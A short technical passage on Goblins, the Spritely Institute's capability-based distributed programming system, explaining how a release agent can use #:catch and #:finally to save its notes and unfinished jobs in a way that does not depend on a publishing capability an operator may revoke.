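The agent's programmer should also prepare for the failure. Goblins, the Spritely Institute's system for writing distributed programs with capabilities, has a `#:catch` option for code that handles an error and a `#:finally` option for code that runs whether or not the call succeeded. The release agent could save its notes and list of unfinished jobs in the `#:finally` code, so that they exist before anyone needs them. Saving them must not require the publishing capability, because an agent that stores its notes through the release service would lose access to them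 when the operator revokes that capability.
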